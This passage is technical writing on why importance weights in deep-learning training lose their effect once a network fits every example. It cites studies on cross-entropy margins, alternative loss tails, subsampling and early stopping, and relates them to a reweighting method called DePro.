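Even ideal sample weights may have little effect if the network can classify every training example correctly. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) reports training image classifiers to tell cats from dogs, with weights that favoured one class by ratios of up to 256 to 1. The weights changed the predictions early in training. After 1,000 epochs the effect had disappeared for most ratios, and models with different weights agreed on 82% of test images, about as often as models that differed only in their random seed (78%). BERT-base showed the same pattern on a small paraphrase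 dataset.

The reason is the shape of the cross-entropy loss, which falls roughly as $e^{-m}$ once a network classifies an example correctly, where $m$ is the example's margin. If two examples have no features in common and their weights are in the ratio 9 to 1, as in the earlier table of 100 examples, the heavier example's margin stays ahead by about $\ln 9 = 2.2$ as gradient descent continues. That gap matters when the margins are 5.2 and 3, but hardly matters once they have grown to 52.2 and 50.

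*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) explains this theoretically and extends the explanation to weights learned together with the model, as in StableNet and DePro. A linear classifier trained on separable data converges to the max-margin classifier whatever the weights. Giving an example a weight of 3 is like including it three times, and the copies don't change which boundary has the largest margin. Whitening the features does change this boundary, but it brought no significant gain on MultiNLI in tests by Holstege and colleagues.

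Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attribute the weights' loss of effect to the exponential tail of the loss function rather than the size of the network. They replaced that tail with one that falls more slowly, such as $1/m$. The two margins above would then settle at a ratio of $\sqrt[3]{9} \approx 2.1$ instead of a fixed difference, so the weights would keep their effect. On two image tasks, networks trained past the point of fitting every example had up to 9% higher test accuracy with this loss than with weighted cross-entropy. DePro could adopt such a loss without changing how it learns its weights.

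Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* that dropping majority examples also works in very large networks, where giving more weight to minority examples failed. DePro could do the same, but balancing the table of 100 examples this way would keep only 20.

The simplest defence of reweighting is that fine-tuning normally stops long before the weights lose their effect. Byrd and Lipton note that BERT usually trains for three or four epochs, whereas its predictions took over 100 epochs to settle under the more extreme weights. They also found that penalizing large coefficients restores some of the effect, and *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) models the early phase in which weights do matter. Clark and colleagues improved BERT's performance on HANS by reweighting, which shows that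 weights can affect BERT within an ordinary training run. But the benefit then depends on when training stops, and that choice can change HANS scores a great deal even without weights.
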